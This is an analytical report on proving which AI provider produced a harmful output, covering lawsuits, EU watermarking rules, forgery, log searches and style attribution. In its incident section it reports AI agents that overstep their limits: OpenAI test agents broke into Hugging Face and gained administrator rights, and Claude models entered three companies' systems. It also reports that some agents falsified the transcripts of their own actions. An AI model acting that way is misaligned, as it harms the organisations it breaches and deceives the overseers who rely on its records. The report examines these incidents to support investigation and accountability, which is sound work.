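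American courts have mostly ruled on whether cases may proceed. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed a mother to proceed with her suit against Character.AI and Google over her son's suicide, and did not accept, at that stage, the companies' defence that the chatbot's output was protected speech (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*). Starbuck's case has also survived a motion to dismiss. He plans to show that Google knew about the problem from two complaints its legal department received before the first of the 22 statements. As a public figure, he must eventually prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that the responsible people knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the risk that they were.

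Other suits are unresolved. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over a false statement that the state's attorney general had sued the company, and in January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to state court. The same month, a woman sued xAI over sexualised images that she alleges Grok made from her photographs. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, she argues that the images were defamatory because they gave the false impression of being real photographs.

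### Whether anyone disputed the conversations

None of the rulings in Georgia, Delaware or Munich depended on whether the company's system had produced the words. OpenAI won in Georgia on the issues of meaning, fault and damages. In Delaware, Adams had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true, so she did not examine whether his screenshots were authentic. Google's argument there about manipulative inputs concerned how Starbuck obtained an output, not whether its system had produced it. OpenAI's "hacking" allegation against The New York Times likewise concerned how its system was prompted.

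In the Munich case, the publishers documented three searches over three weeks. The third, on 10 February, returned much the same text after they had complained to Google twice. This repetition is good evidence that the text came from Google, because a single faked screenshot can't explain it. Among other defences, Google argued that the requested order was too vague, that the overviews were not its own assertions and that it deserved the protection given to hosting services. PPC Land lists no claim that the overviews were fake. Even if Google had disputed their origin, the publishers would not have faced a strict test, because claimants in German interim proceedings only have to make their facts credible.

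The published decisions probably over-represent genuine outputs, so they don't show that courts will find origin easy to decide. Companies can check their own records before they respond, and a false denial would be risky if the other side could later obtain those records. Claimants with faked evidence may also give up before any judge rules.

### The EU's duty to mark AI output

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act could give claimants better evidence than a screenshot. It requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to make the content detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The Act counts a business that offers an AI system under its own name as a provider, even if another company built the model. An airline with its own branded chatbot may therefore be a provider, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns. The airline can rely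 on a watermark that Anthropic adds to the text, but the airline remains responsible for complying with the Act. A watermark match would then point to Anthropic, although the airline had the legal duty to mark the text.

The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026. It requires two layers of marking for images, audio, video, and text inside files such as PDFs: digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Plain text, such as a chat reply, can't carry metadata and needs only the watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark. The garlic advice could easily be that short, in which case the cook would have no mark to test.

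Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the duty also excludes source code, so someone harmed by malicious code can't expect to find a mark in it. The guidelines list AI translation among the minor alterations that need no marking, although Claude's watermark can still appear in a translation.

| Date | What applies |
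|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The marking duty, for systems new to the EU market |
| 2 December 2026 | The marking duty, for systems already on the market before August |
| 2 February 2027 | The code's deadline for making companies' watermark detectors work together |

The February deadline applies to companies that signed the code. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) correctly traces the deadline to the code, while the law firm Paul, Weiss presents it as a deferral of the Act's own obligations. The measure due by then is meant to let people check a file without trying each company's detector in turn.

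A company that breaks the marking rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit. The cook could complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules, but a fine wouldn't compensate her. She would still need a civil claim to recover her losses, and the Munich court confirmed that the AI Act does not displace such claims.

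### What the EU rules require about forged marks

The code treats forgery mostly as something for providers to test. Companies that sign it must assess how well their marks resist copying, removal and modification, and measure whether their tools can tell if someone has changed a mark "to misrepresent the origin of the content". The code lets each company choose which attacks are plausible and sets no maximum success rate for those attacks. Until common tests exist, companies may use their own.

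The Commission's guidelines define robustness in a way that also covers forgery. A marking system must distinguish the provider's content from other content even under deliberate attack. A detector fails this requirement when it accepts a forged text, just as it does when it misses a genuine text that someone has paraphrased.

Article 50(2) requires only what is technically feasible and generally accepted as good practice. The European Commission states that companies need not adopt methods that are still experimental. The signature-based watermark of Lin and colleagues has proofs of unforgeability but no working version for a chatbot, so it would almost certainly not be required. A company could therefore comply with Article 50(2) while using a text watermark that a determined person could forge.

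Under the code, companies should prohibit users from removing or tampering with metadata. That prohibition does not clearly cover someone who imitates a watermark in a new text, and it binds people only through the company's terms of use. A forger who never opened an account may not have agreed to those terms.

### Whether a match creates a presumption

The code does not create a legal presumption that text with a matching watermark came from the company's model. A court must accept a presumption unless the other side disproves it, so if there were one, the cook could submit the detector's result and the company would have to prove that its model did not write the advice. Even a company's adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence that it has complied with the Act.

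The purpose of the marking duty is also a reason not to read a presumption into it. The mark must show that AI generated or manipulated the content, but the code only encourages companies to add their name, the system's name and the time to the metadata. The European Commission adds that a mark should not influence decisions about whether content, such as a defamatory article, is illegal.

The code also lets companies restrict access to text detectors because the detectors may give "misleading or low-confidence results". It would be strange for a court to treat a detector's result as binding on the company unless disproved. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg interprets Claude's watermark as cautiously as Anthropic does.

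There is still an argument for some kind of presumption, because the provider holds the key, runs the detector and keeps the logs, so it can investigate a match far more easily than the cook can. The Munich court used a similar argument about control when it held Google responsible for its overviews. A court could require the provider to respond to a match with evidence, while leaving the final burden of proof on the claimant. That would account for the provider's better access without letting a forged match win the case automatically.

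The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, could help the cook prove part of a claim. It lets courts presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. In some circumstances they may also presume that the defect caused the harm. Neither presumption establishes whose product it was, so the cook would still have to show that the advice came from the company's model.

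The code makes detector results more useful as evidence in court. Anyone with access to a company's detector can download a signed result, which includes a hash of the submitted content and the time of the check. A newspaper could use it to prove that the detector reported a match in March even if the company changed the tool in April. The signature shows that the result is authentic, but a forged text can also produce a match.

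### Remedies against the person who forges

China has the most direct rule. Its *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 2025, prohibit people from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the required labels, and from supplying tools to do so. They also prohibit using improper labels to harm others' lawful interests. Since the labels in a file's metadata include the name or code of the service that made it, the Measures cover a person who labels a fake picture with a rival's name. They are less useful against a faked chat screenshot that has no label.

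In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits false "copyright management information", such as the wrong author's or owner's name on a picture. A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation. But the prohibition covers only people who act knowingly and intend to help or conceal copyright infringement. Someone who forges OpenAI's mark on violent propaganda to embarrass the company probably doesn't intend either. A statistical text watermark also may not count as copyright management information, because it need not identify an author or owner.

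Defamation law is better suited to cases where someone fakes a conversation to frame an AI company. A claim that a company's chatbot urges children to hurt themselves can seriously damage the company. A famous AI company would probably have to meet the demanding standard for public figures, but this is easier when the person who faked the conversation knows that it is false. People who shared the fake in good faith would usually not be liable. The company would also have to identify the forger and prove that its model didn't produce the conversation.

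False-endorsement and false-origin claims under the Lanham Act, the US trademark law, are more promising against businesses because they concern commercial uses that are likely to confuse people about who made or approved a product. A reseller that charges for GPT-5 and delivers a cheaper model is an obvious target, since it uses OpenAI's name to make the sale. These claims are much harder to bring against an anonymous critic who posts a fake screenshot and sells nothing.

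In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using stolen customer credentials to bypass the safety controls on its Azure OpenAI Service and generate harmful images. The dispute was over stolen access to a real system, so it did not test whether a provider can recover damages for content its model never made.

### The argument from denial

Forgery gives providers an argument too. If outsiders can forge marks, a company could try to disown any harmful output that carries its mark:

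1. People can make content pass the company's detector without using its model.
2. This content passed the detector.
3. Therefore, the match gives no reason to think that the company's model generated it.

The first two statements support the conclusion only with the unstated premise that because forgery is possible, it is likely enough in this case to cancel out the match. Courts don't usually reason this way about other evidence. People can forge signatures on contracts, but a defendant who says "someone could have forged mine" has not yet given a reason to think that anyone did.

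The size of the gap depends on how common forgery is. Suppose a court considers 100 disputed texts, 90 genuine and 10 forged, and the detector matches 80% of the genuine texts and 60% of the forgeries. It will match 72 genuine texts and 6 forgeries, so 92% of the matches will be genuine. For only half the matches to be genuine, about 57 of the 100 texts would have to be forgeries. These figures are illustrative, but a company that relies on the argument needs some evidence that forgeries are common, or that the disputed text is one.

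A forged watermark is more plausible if an anonymous account published the text during a campaign against the company, and less plausible if a customer found it in an ordinary conversation about dinner. It also matters whether the company has searched its records for the conversation and is willing to disclose what it found.

Research on other media suggests that false denials can sway the public. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the problem that liars can more easily dismiss real recordings as fake as people learn about deepfakes. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed reports of their own scandals as misinformation gained support if participants had read about the scandal, but generally not if they had watched a video of it.

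A chatbot transcript is text, so people might believe a provider's false denial. However, the experiments measured support for politicians, not trust in companies. They also don't show how a judge would respond after hearing from experts and seeing the records. The court that heard Tesla's deepfake argument was suspicious of it.

Better marks would make it harder for a company to deny that it produced the content. If only the company's secret key can produce a valid signature, the signature protects the company from forgers but also keeps it from plausibly disowning what it signed, a property cryptographers call non-repudiation. OpenAI could still claim that someone had stolen its key, but it would then have to explain why it had not withdrawn the certificate.

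Today's text watermarks are weaker evidence against a provider that denies generating a text, and a company that wants to keep that denial available has a reason not to improve them. The EU's robustness requirement gives companies a reason to improve them. If a company tells a court that its watermark is easy to forge, the regulator has a reason to ask what the company's own tests found and whether it could have used a better watermark.

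## Provider logs and the investigation of incidents

A company that says the watermark on a harmful text was forged can search its own records for the text. The search should find the text if the company's model wrote it and the record still exists, and should find nothing if someone forged it. But the company usually runs the search itself, so outsiders have to trust its report of the result.

### Searching stored outputs

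The simplest way for a provider to search its logs is to look for an exact copy of the disputed text. It can do this without keeping the text of its replies, by storing a hash of each reply and comparing it with the hash of the disputed text. But changing one comma produces a different hash, and people who accuse a chatbot often quote only part of a reply or retype it from a screenshot.

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed a search that tolerates changes. The provider converts every stored output into a list of numbers that represents its content, does the same for the disputed text, and looks for the closest match:

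$$\text{score} = \max_i \frac{\mathbf{y}' \cdot \mathbf{y}_i}{|\mathbf{y}'|\,|\mathbf{y}_i|}.$$

Here $\mathbf{y}'$ is the disputed text and $\mathbf{y}_i$ is the $i$-th stored output. An identical text scores 1, and the provider reports a match if the score is above a threshold. An older method, which ranks the stored texts by the words they share with the disputed text, worked better in the experiments.

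The search found every unedited reply. The researchers then had another model rewrite the replies, and set the threshold so that 1% of human texts would match by mistake. In one test with 3,000 stored answers, the search found 98% of the most heavily rewritten ones, while a green-list watermark was still detectable in only 56%. With 15 million stored outputs, the search found 97% of rewritten passages based on old books and 80% of those based on Wikipedia.

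The Wikipedia figure had been 90% with one million stored outputs, so a larger database made the search less accurate. A provider's real database would be far larger. The New York Times and the other News Plaintiffs suing OpenAI say the company has compressed tens of billions of ChatGPT logs, at least several hundred times the number in the experiment.

Very short texts are also hard to trace. Given only 20 tokens, the search found fewer than a quarter of rewritten passages, though its accuracy levelled off at around 50 tokens. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* cites a finding that five rounds of rewriting can cut the accuracy of such searches by 75%, but adds that the rewritten texts may not have kept their original meaning.

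*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, covers five approaches: logging, watermarks, signed metadata, patterns built into a model's weights, and detectors that judge style. Puccetti rates logging as the most resistant to editing and as equal to watermarking at telling AI text from human text. These ratings add little independent evidence, because they are one expert's judgement and the only logging method in the study's summary table is the one from Krishna and colleagues. Puccetti recommends logging for general chatbots only as a possible supplement to watermarks and metadata.

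For images and audio, a provider can store a fingerprint of a file's characteristic features instead of the file itself, which protects privacy better. Puccetti explains that researchers have not studied fingerprinting for text because a passage has few features distinctive enough to use.

A match between a text and a provider's log shows that similar words appeared in a reply, but not who first wrote them. If a chatbot once recited the Gettysburg Address, Lincoln's speech will match the log perfectly. The stored prompt would show why the chatbot produced those words, so a full log is much more useful than a database of outputs alone.

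An altered output would also match. The festival guide with the wrong bus time would score very close to 1, so someone has to read it alongside the stored reply.

### When the record is missing

Providers don't keep all their logs. OpenAI used to delete temporary chats and API outputs after 30 days, according to Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. In May 2025, a US court ordered the company to preserve logs it would otherwise delete, but the court had relaxed the order by October, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI has also argued that it does not control the chat logs of its large business customers, according to News Plaintiffs.

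Puccetti points out that keeping every reply would prevent users from exercising their right to have their conversations erased under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Models that people run on their own computers also have no central log to search.

How much a missing entry proves therefore depends on how much the provider has kept. Suppose the provider can still find a share $r$ of the genuine replies from the relevant product and period. A genuine reply will then be missing with probability $1-r$, while a fake will almost always be missing. So a missing entry is about

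$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

times as likely if the reply is fake. If the provider can find 99% of genuine replies, the ratio is 100, which is strong evidence. At 50%, it is only 2. A provider that announces "we found no record of this conversation" without disclosing what it deletes has left out the figure that matters most.

### Disputes over access

OpenAI may have run this kind of check on disputed outputs soon after The New York Times sued it. The news plaintiffs, citing an OpenAI witness, allege that the company searched its API logs for the examples in Exhibit J, the newspaper's collection of copied articles. They also allege that OpenAI later told the court it could not readily search its ChatGPT logs, although it had already built tools to search large sets of conversations. OpenAI rejects their account, and according to MLex, it defends the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it has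 spent on the process.

OpenAI offered to search for conversations involving the publishers' work and hand over only those. Magistrate Judge Wang rejected the offer and ordered the company to produce the full 20 million conversations, and Judge Stein upheld that decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The law firm Anderson Kill had suggested in *OpenAI's Discovery Dispute* (2025) that the dispute could become the first significant test of when a company must disclose an AI system's logs.

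Even a court order did not immediately give the publishers usable records. OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand per conversation according to Wang. She called the data "unusable", and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January. The publishers say OpenAI also replaced over a million of the conversations originally selected because it had kept deleting logs, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Replacing conversations doesn't necessarily distort a sample, but the publishers argue that the replacements left out too many conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up news articles online.

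A random sample can show how often a model produces a kind of output, but this one would be of little use for checking a single screenshot, which requires a search of the full log. The sample consists of conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). If OpenAI had at least ten billion conversations from that period, the chance that any particular one is in the sample is at most one in 500. OpenAI also removed identifying details, so a match wouldn't lead to an account.

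Millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit wrote the prompts in those conversations. OpenAI objected that disclosure would ignore long-standing privacy standards, The Decoder reported. A further order required the company to give the same 20 million logs to a second group of plaintiffs, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025).

Families have faced a different problem after deaths, because they want one person's records. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI over her killing, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the belief of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her, that she was spying on him. Fortune (2025) reported that the publicly available chats contain no specific discussion of killing her, and that the estate claims OpenAI declined to provide the full history. According to TechBriefly's *Estate sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT drove man to murder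 his mother* (2025), the estate says OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had relied on a full chat history to defend itself against a suit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine. It argued that a "full reading" showed ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI may have had a good legal reason to treat the Adams estate differently. But excerpts can mislead no matter which side chooses them, since a family might omit the warnings and a company might omit the encouragement. A court can judge the cause of a harmful reply fairly only if both sides can read the whole conversation.

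### A genuine entry under the wrong name

A provider's log can accurately record what a model produced but identify the wrong person as the user. In August 2026, malware took over Claude users' active sessions and used up the service they had paid for. After someone logs in, a website normally keeps their browser logged in for a while, so whoever controls the session doesn't need the password. OECD's *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* reports that Anthropic responded by revoking access, removing payment methods and refunding the affected users.

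The OECD's description mentions unauthorised charges and breaches of privacy, but not harmful content. If a thief had asked Claude for a threatening letter, Anthropic's log would have contained a real prompt and a real reply under the victim's account. A search for the letter would have found an exact match, and the police might have gone to the victim's home. The same could happen when thieves use stolen credentials, as in the case Microsoft brought in 2024 over its Azure OpenAI Service. A reseller's account poses a milder version of the problem, because one name in the log may stand for thousands of customers.

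An investigator should treat the account named in a log as a lead, and check whether the device, location and time fit the account holder's usual behaviour. Those details are some of the most sensitive in the log. A provider that deletes them early protects its users' privacy, but makes it harder for a victim of account theft to prove that someone else wrote the prompt.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

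In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI held nearly all the records of what the agents did, including transcripts of their actions and reasoning and the messages they left for one another. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

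METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually open account of what the outside investigators could check. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, where they could request data but not search the company's systems themselves. At first, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board.

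To estimate how much of the activity these transcripts covered, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. They attributed about 95% of the agents to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. They could not run the internal model to compare its behaviour with the transcripts because OpenAI had deactivated it.

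METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record so that it showed one command when the computer had run another. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages significantly, but could not rule it out.

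OpenAI chose 13 July as the end of the investigation period because the last meaningful attack took place that day. Hugging Face separately reported, from its own records, that it had cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts were consistent with this. The agreement is stronger evidence than records from either company alone, because the two companies have different interests.

The outsiders also depended on OpenAI to make sense of the data. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though some of the agents under investigation ran on that model. The model made mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI did not pay METR but gave it API credits, and METR used about $400,000 worth.

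OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except what the report notes. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, a reader blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and called for access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

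### Anthropic's review of its own tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test sessions and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, none of the three organisations had noticed before Anthropic tried to notify them, and at the end of July Anthropic was still trying to reach one.

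Anthropic's session records showed where the intrusions came from. Without them, a victim that later discovered an intrusion might have blamed a human hacker or the wrong AI company. Once notified, a victim could check Anthropic's account against its own records of what happened on its systems and when. But it could not check whether there were only three incidents, because that would require access to all 141,006 sessions.

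OpenAI's and Anthropic's admissions are easier to believe than denials would have been, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to keep quiet. This is a stronger reason to believe what they admitted about where the incidents originated than to believe their explanations. Anthropic described the incidents as more of an operational failure than a failure of alignment (training a model to do what people intend). That explanation is better for its reputation, so it needs more outside checking.

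### How incident databases screen reports

Most people who study AI failures don't see any logs and rely on incident databases, many of which draw on news coverage. The OECD's monitor links each entry to news articles, and labels its summary and its reasons for including the event as AI-generated. For the stolen Claude sessions, the reasons given are that the event involved an AI system and that harm occurred. Those criteria sort reports by type but don't test whether the articles are true.

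A fake could get through such a screen if enough outlets covered it. Ten articles based on the same screenshot are one piece of evidence, but a program summarising them may treat them as independent confirmation. For example, an automatic summary of the coverage of Grok's "apology" could have attributed to xAI a statement it never made.

It is unclear whether any incident database has withdrawn a report because someone had fabricated the AI output. A database that withdraws one should leave a visible notice rather than delete the entry, because researchers may already have counted it. Databases could also record whether each claim rests on a screenshot, a share link, a provider's confirmation or a court record. Readers could then exclude claims based on screenshots when calculating how often a company's model fails.

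### Making the records easier to trust

Several remedies would make outsiders less dependent on the provider's word.

| Remedy | What it can prove | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has changed or removed an entry since a certain date | Low, if only hashes leave the company |
| Signed outputs | The provider's system issued this exact text | Moderate, because the user can't plausibly deny a leaked conversation |
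| Hardware attestation | A particular model and program ran on a genuine chip | Low, because the proof needn't contain the conversation |
| Outside custody | The provider hasn't altered the copy that someone else holds | High for full conversations, low for hashes |

#### Tamper-evident logs

In a tamper-evident log, each entry's hash depends on the one before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

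where $e_i$ is the new entry, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the two together. If the provider publishes the latest hash every day, it can't later rewrite an old conversation without changing every hash that follows. A related design arranges the hashes in a tree. The provider can then prove that one reply is among a billion by disclosing about 30 hashes, without revealing any other conversation.

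A falsely accused provider has to prove that a reply is not in the log. Outsiders need to know that the log is complete, and they cannot use hashes to detect an entry that the provider never recorded. Deletion is easier to handle because the provider can erase the text of a conversation and keep only its hash, which shows that an entry once existed but not what it contained. The provider should add a random secret to each entry before hashing it, so that people cannot guess a short message and check the guess against the hash.

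#### Signed outputs

If a provider digitally signed every reply, users would no longer need its log to prove what a chatbot had told them. A home cook who got botulism after following a chatbot's advice about garlic in oil could show a court the signed reply. Puccetti sees no practical way yet to attach signed metadata to ordinary chat replies, so a provider would have to offer the signature as a separate file. Many users would never save that file, so a missing signature would be weak evidence that a reply was fabricated.

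The signature should cover the prompt as well as the reply. Otherwise, someone could publish the playwright's villain speech with a valid signature and leave out the request for a villain.

#### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement that identifies the software and model it has loaded. This is most useful against resellers that secretly substitute a cheaper model, because a customer could check the statement to see which model is running. If the statement also includes hashes of the prompt and reply, it links that exchange to that model. However, the customer must trust the chip's manufacturer, and the statement can't show who typed the prompt or whether a web page contained hidden instructions.

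#### Outside custody

Puccetti suggests that a trusted authority run a central verifier where anyone could submit a text. The verifier would check for signed metadata and, if it found none, send the text to each participating provider's detector. People could ask in one place, but the answers would still come from the providers. Stronger protection would require an outside body to hold the records itself, and a full copy of everyone's conversations would attract thieves, governments and litigants.

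Letting outsiders inspect the records on the provider's machines avoids that second copy but leaves the provider in control. The News Plaintiffs inspected OpenAI's training data this way in 2024. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one machine. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

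A less intrusive option would be for the provider to deposit only hashes with an outside body each day. In a dispute, the provider would disclose the one conversation at issue, and the outside body would check it against the stored hash. Nobody else's conversation would leave the provider, and a judge could tell whether the provider had edited the record after the accusation. The provider would still have to record each conversation accurately before hashing it.

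## Which attribution evidence should count

Suppose an anonymous account posts a 600-word diet plan that tells people with diabetes to stop taking insulin, and claims that an AI company's chatbot wrote it. A newspaper has the text tested, and the company's detector reports a watermark match. There are three possible explanations:

- *Genuine*: the company's model generated the text.
- *Forged*: someone made a text from elsewhere pass the detector.
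- *Unrelated*: the text has no connection to the company's watermark key and matched by chance.

A match may barely help distinguish a genuine text from a forged one. It distinguishes the first explanation from the last very well, and those are usually the two that people have in mind when they ask only whether there is a match.

### Comparing the explanations

The likelihood ratio measures how well a piece of evidence separates two explanations. For a match, it is

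$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{genuine})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{forged})}.$$

A ratio of 100 means that a match is 100 times as probable for genuine text as for falsely attributed text, and a ratio of 1 means that a match doesn't help tell them apart. Multiplying the odds that the text is genuine before the test by the ratio gives the odds after a match.

The false positive rate is the probability that unrelated text produces a match, so it doesn't appear in this ratio. A detector that almost never matches unrelated text by chance can still accept most forgeries.

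The numbers in the following example are illustrative. Before the test, an investigator gives the diet plan a 50% chance of being genuine, 10% of being forged and 40% of being unrelated. The detector matches 95% of genuine texts, 80% of forgeries and one unrelated text in a million. After a match, the probability that the text is genuine is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.80 + 0.4 \times 0.000001} \approx 0.86.$$

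The investigator then asks for a search of the company's log. If the log is honest, the search reports a match with probability 0.98 for a genuine text and 0.01 for a forged one, whatever the detector found. A forged text can match because the search can confuse similar replies.

| What the investigator knows | Genuine | Forged | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| A match | 86% | 14% | Almost 0% |
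| A match and a log entry | 99.8% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| A match and no log entry | 11% | 89% | Almost 0% |

The match rules out chance, but it only moves the odds of genuine against forged from 5 to 1 to about 6 to 1, because forgeries pass nearly as often as genuine texts. Even a detector with a false positive rate of one in a trillion would leave the probability that the text is genuine at 86%. Checking the log changes the odds much more, with a likelihood ratio of 98 if the text is there and about 1/50 if it isn't.

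The log also matters more than the investigator's starting assumptions. Someone who initially gives forgery and genuine output a 30% chance each would be only 54% sure that the diet plan is genuine after the match, but 99% sure with a log entry as well.

### When the log can't settle it

If the company has deleted half of its records, a genuine text has only a 50% chance of being in the log. Finding no entry then lowers the probability that the text is genuine from 86% to 75%, rather than to 11%.

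The company might also misreport the result. If the log is nearly complete but the company would hide a genuine entry 30% of the time, its report that no entry exists leaves the probability at about 65%. If the company would always hide a genuine entry, its denial doesn't change the probability, though an admission would still count in full.

Even the 99.8% figure applies only to whether the model generated the text. If the original reply read "never stop taking insulin" and someone deleted "never", the watermark and the log search could both still match. An investigator therefore has to compare the posted version with the log entry, including the prompt.

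### What each kind of evidence can support

| Evidence | What a match supports | Who can fake it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot or pasted transcript | Very little on its own | Anyone | Anyone can compare it with the product, but seldom conclusively |
| Share link | This exchange took place on the provider's service | Someone who can alter the provider's site | Anyone, until the user removes the page |
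| Style identification | The text resembles one company's usual output | Anyone who can imitate the style | Anyone with a capable model |
| Watermark | A tool with the key processed the content, or someone forged the mark | People who have studied marked outputs, with very uneven success in experiments | Approved organisations for text, anyone for most images and audio |
| Signed metadata | The signer's tool issued this exact file with this record | Someone with a stolen signing key | Anyone |
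| Provider log | An account received this output in reply to this prompt | The provider, unless the log is tamper-evident | The provider, and outsiders it admits or a court appoints |

Nearly all the evidence that is hard for outsiders to fake depends on something the provider controls. Signed metadata is the main kind that outsiders can check without the provider, but an ordinary chat reply can't carry it. An accuser with a harmful paragraph therefore starts with a screenshot or a judgement about its style.

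### Recognising a model by its style

Recent models are surprisingly good at identifying which company's model wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, collected short stories, news articles and op-eds from 34 models made by 11 companies. They asked leading models to name the company behind each text, without a list of candidates or web access. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The models compare a text with the habits they associate with each company's models, such as clichés and invented quotes for Google's Gemini.

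For the other eight companies, accuracy was at most 35%. The models usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation (training one model on another's outputs) may be the reason.

People could therefore blame Anthropic for a harmful text that Kimi K3 wrote, even if nobody forged anything. Suppose Claude and Kimi are equally likely to have written a text. The answer "Claude" appears about 98% of the time if Claude wrote it and more than half the time if Kimi did, so the likelihood ratio is below 2. That answer therefore raises the probability that Claude wrote the text from 50% to about two-thirds at most. A test for Claude's watermark would help, unless Kimi had learned the watermark along with the style.

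Accuracy also depends on which model makes the attribution. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), which used political analysis texts, Llama 3.3 70B was right about 24% of the time without task-specific training, close to chance. Claude recognised 79% of its own texts but only 44% of those by Mistral's model. A classifier trained for the task did much better, with an F1 score of 0.945 for Gemini, the hardest model to recognise. F1 counts both missed and wrong identifications and has a maximum of 1.

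In *StoryScope* (2026), classifiers that used a story's full text distinguished between five AI models and human writers with an average F1 of at least 99.5%. A classifier that used only features of the storytelling scored 68.4%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Most of the signal is therefore in the wording, which is the easiest part to rewrite or imitate. A classifier limited to these six sources also can't correctly attribute a story from a seventh.

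High accuracy on undisguised text does not show that a style is hard to fake, because a forger would copy the same features that a checker relying on style looks for.

Image generators also leave faint patterns, which researchers call fingerprints, in their pictures, even without a watermark. In *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026), a system that had only one example from each generator reached a mean average precision of 53.3%, which is too low to justify accusing anyone. A score of 100% would mean that the right generator's images always came first in the search results.

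*SPRINT* (2025) identified which of 12 known models made an image with 99.17% accuracy on a dataset of faces, and distinguished among six closely related versions of one model with 98.83% accuracy. It describes earlier fingerprints as "extremely brittle" against attackers who know how the check works. SPRINT's check includes a secret task hidden from the attacker, and attempts to remove or forge the fingerprint succeeded at most 1% of the time. But whoever holds the secret controls the check, just as a company does with a private watermark key. The 99% figure also applies only when one of the 12 models made the picture, and a real investigator seldom knows that.

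### Confidence levels and conflicting signals

Microsoft's report by Young and colleagues proposes a strict rule for what the public should see. They worked through 60 combinations of results from Content Credentials, watermarks and fingerprints. (Their fingerprints are not a model's style but short codes calculated from a file, which a checker looks up in a database.) Only 20 combinations gave high confidence, and they all came down to two situations:

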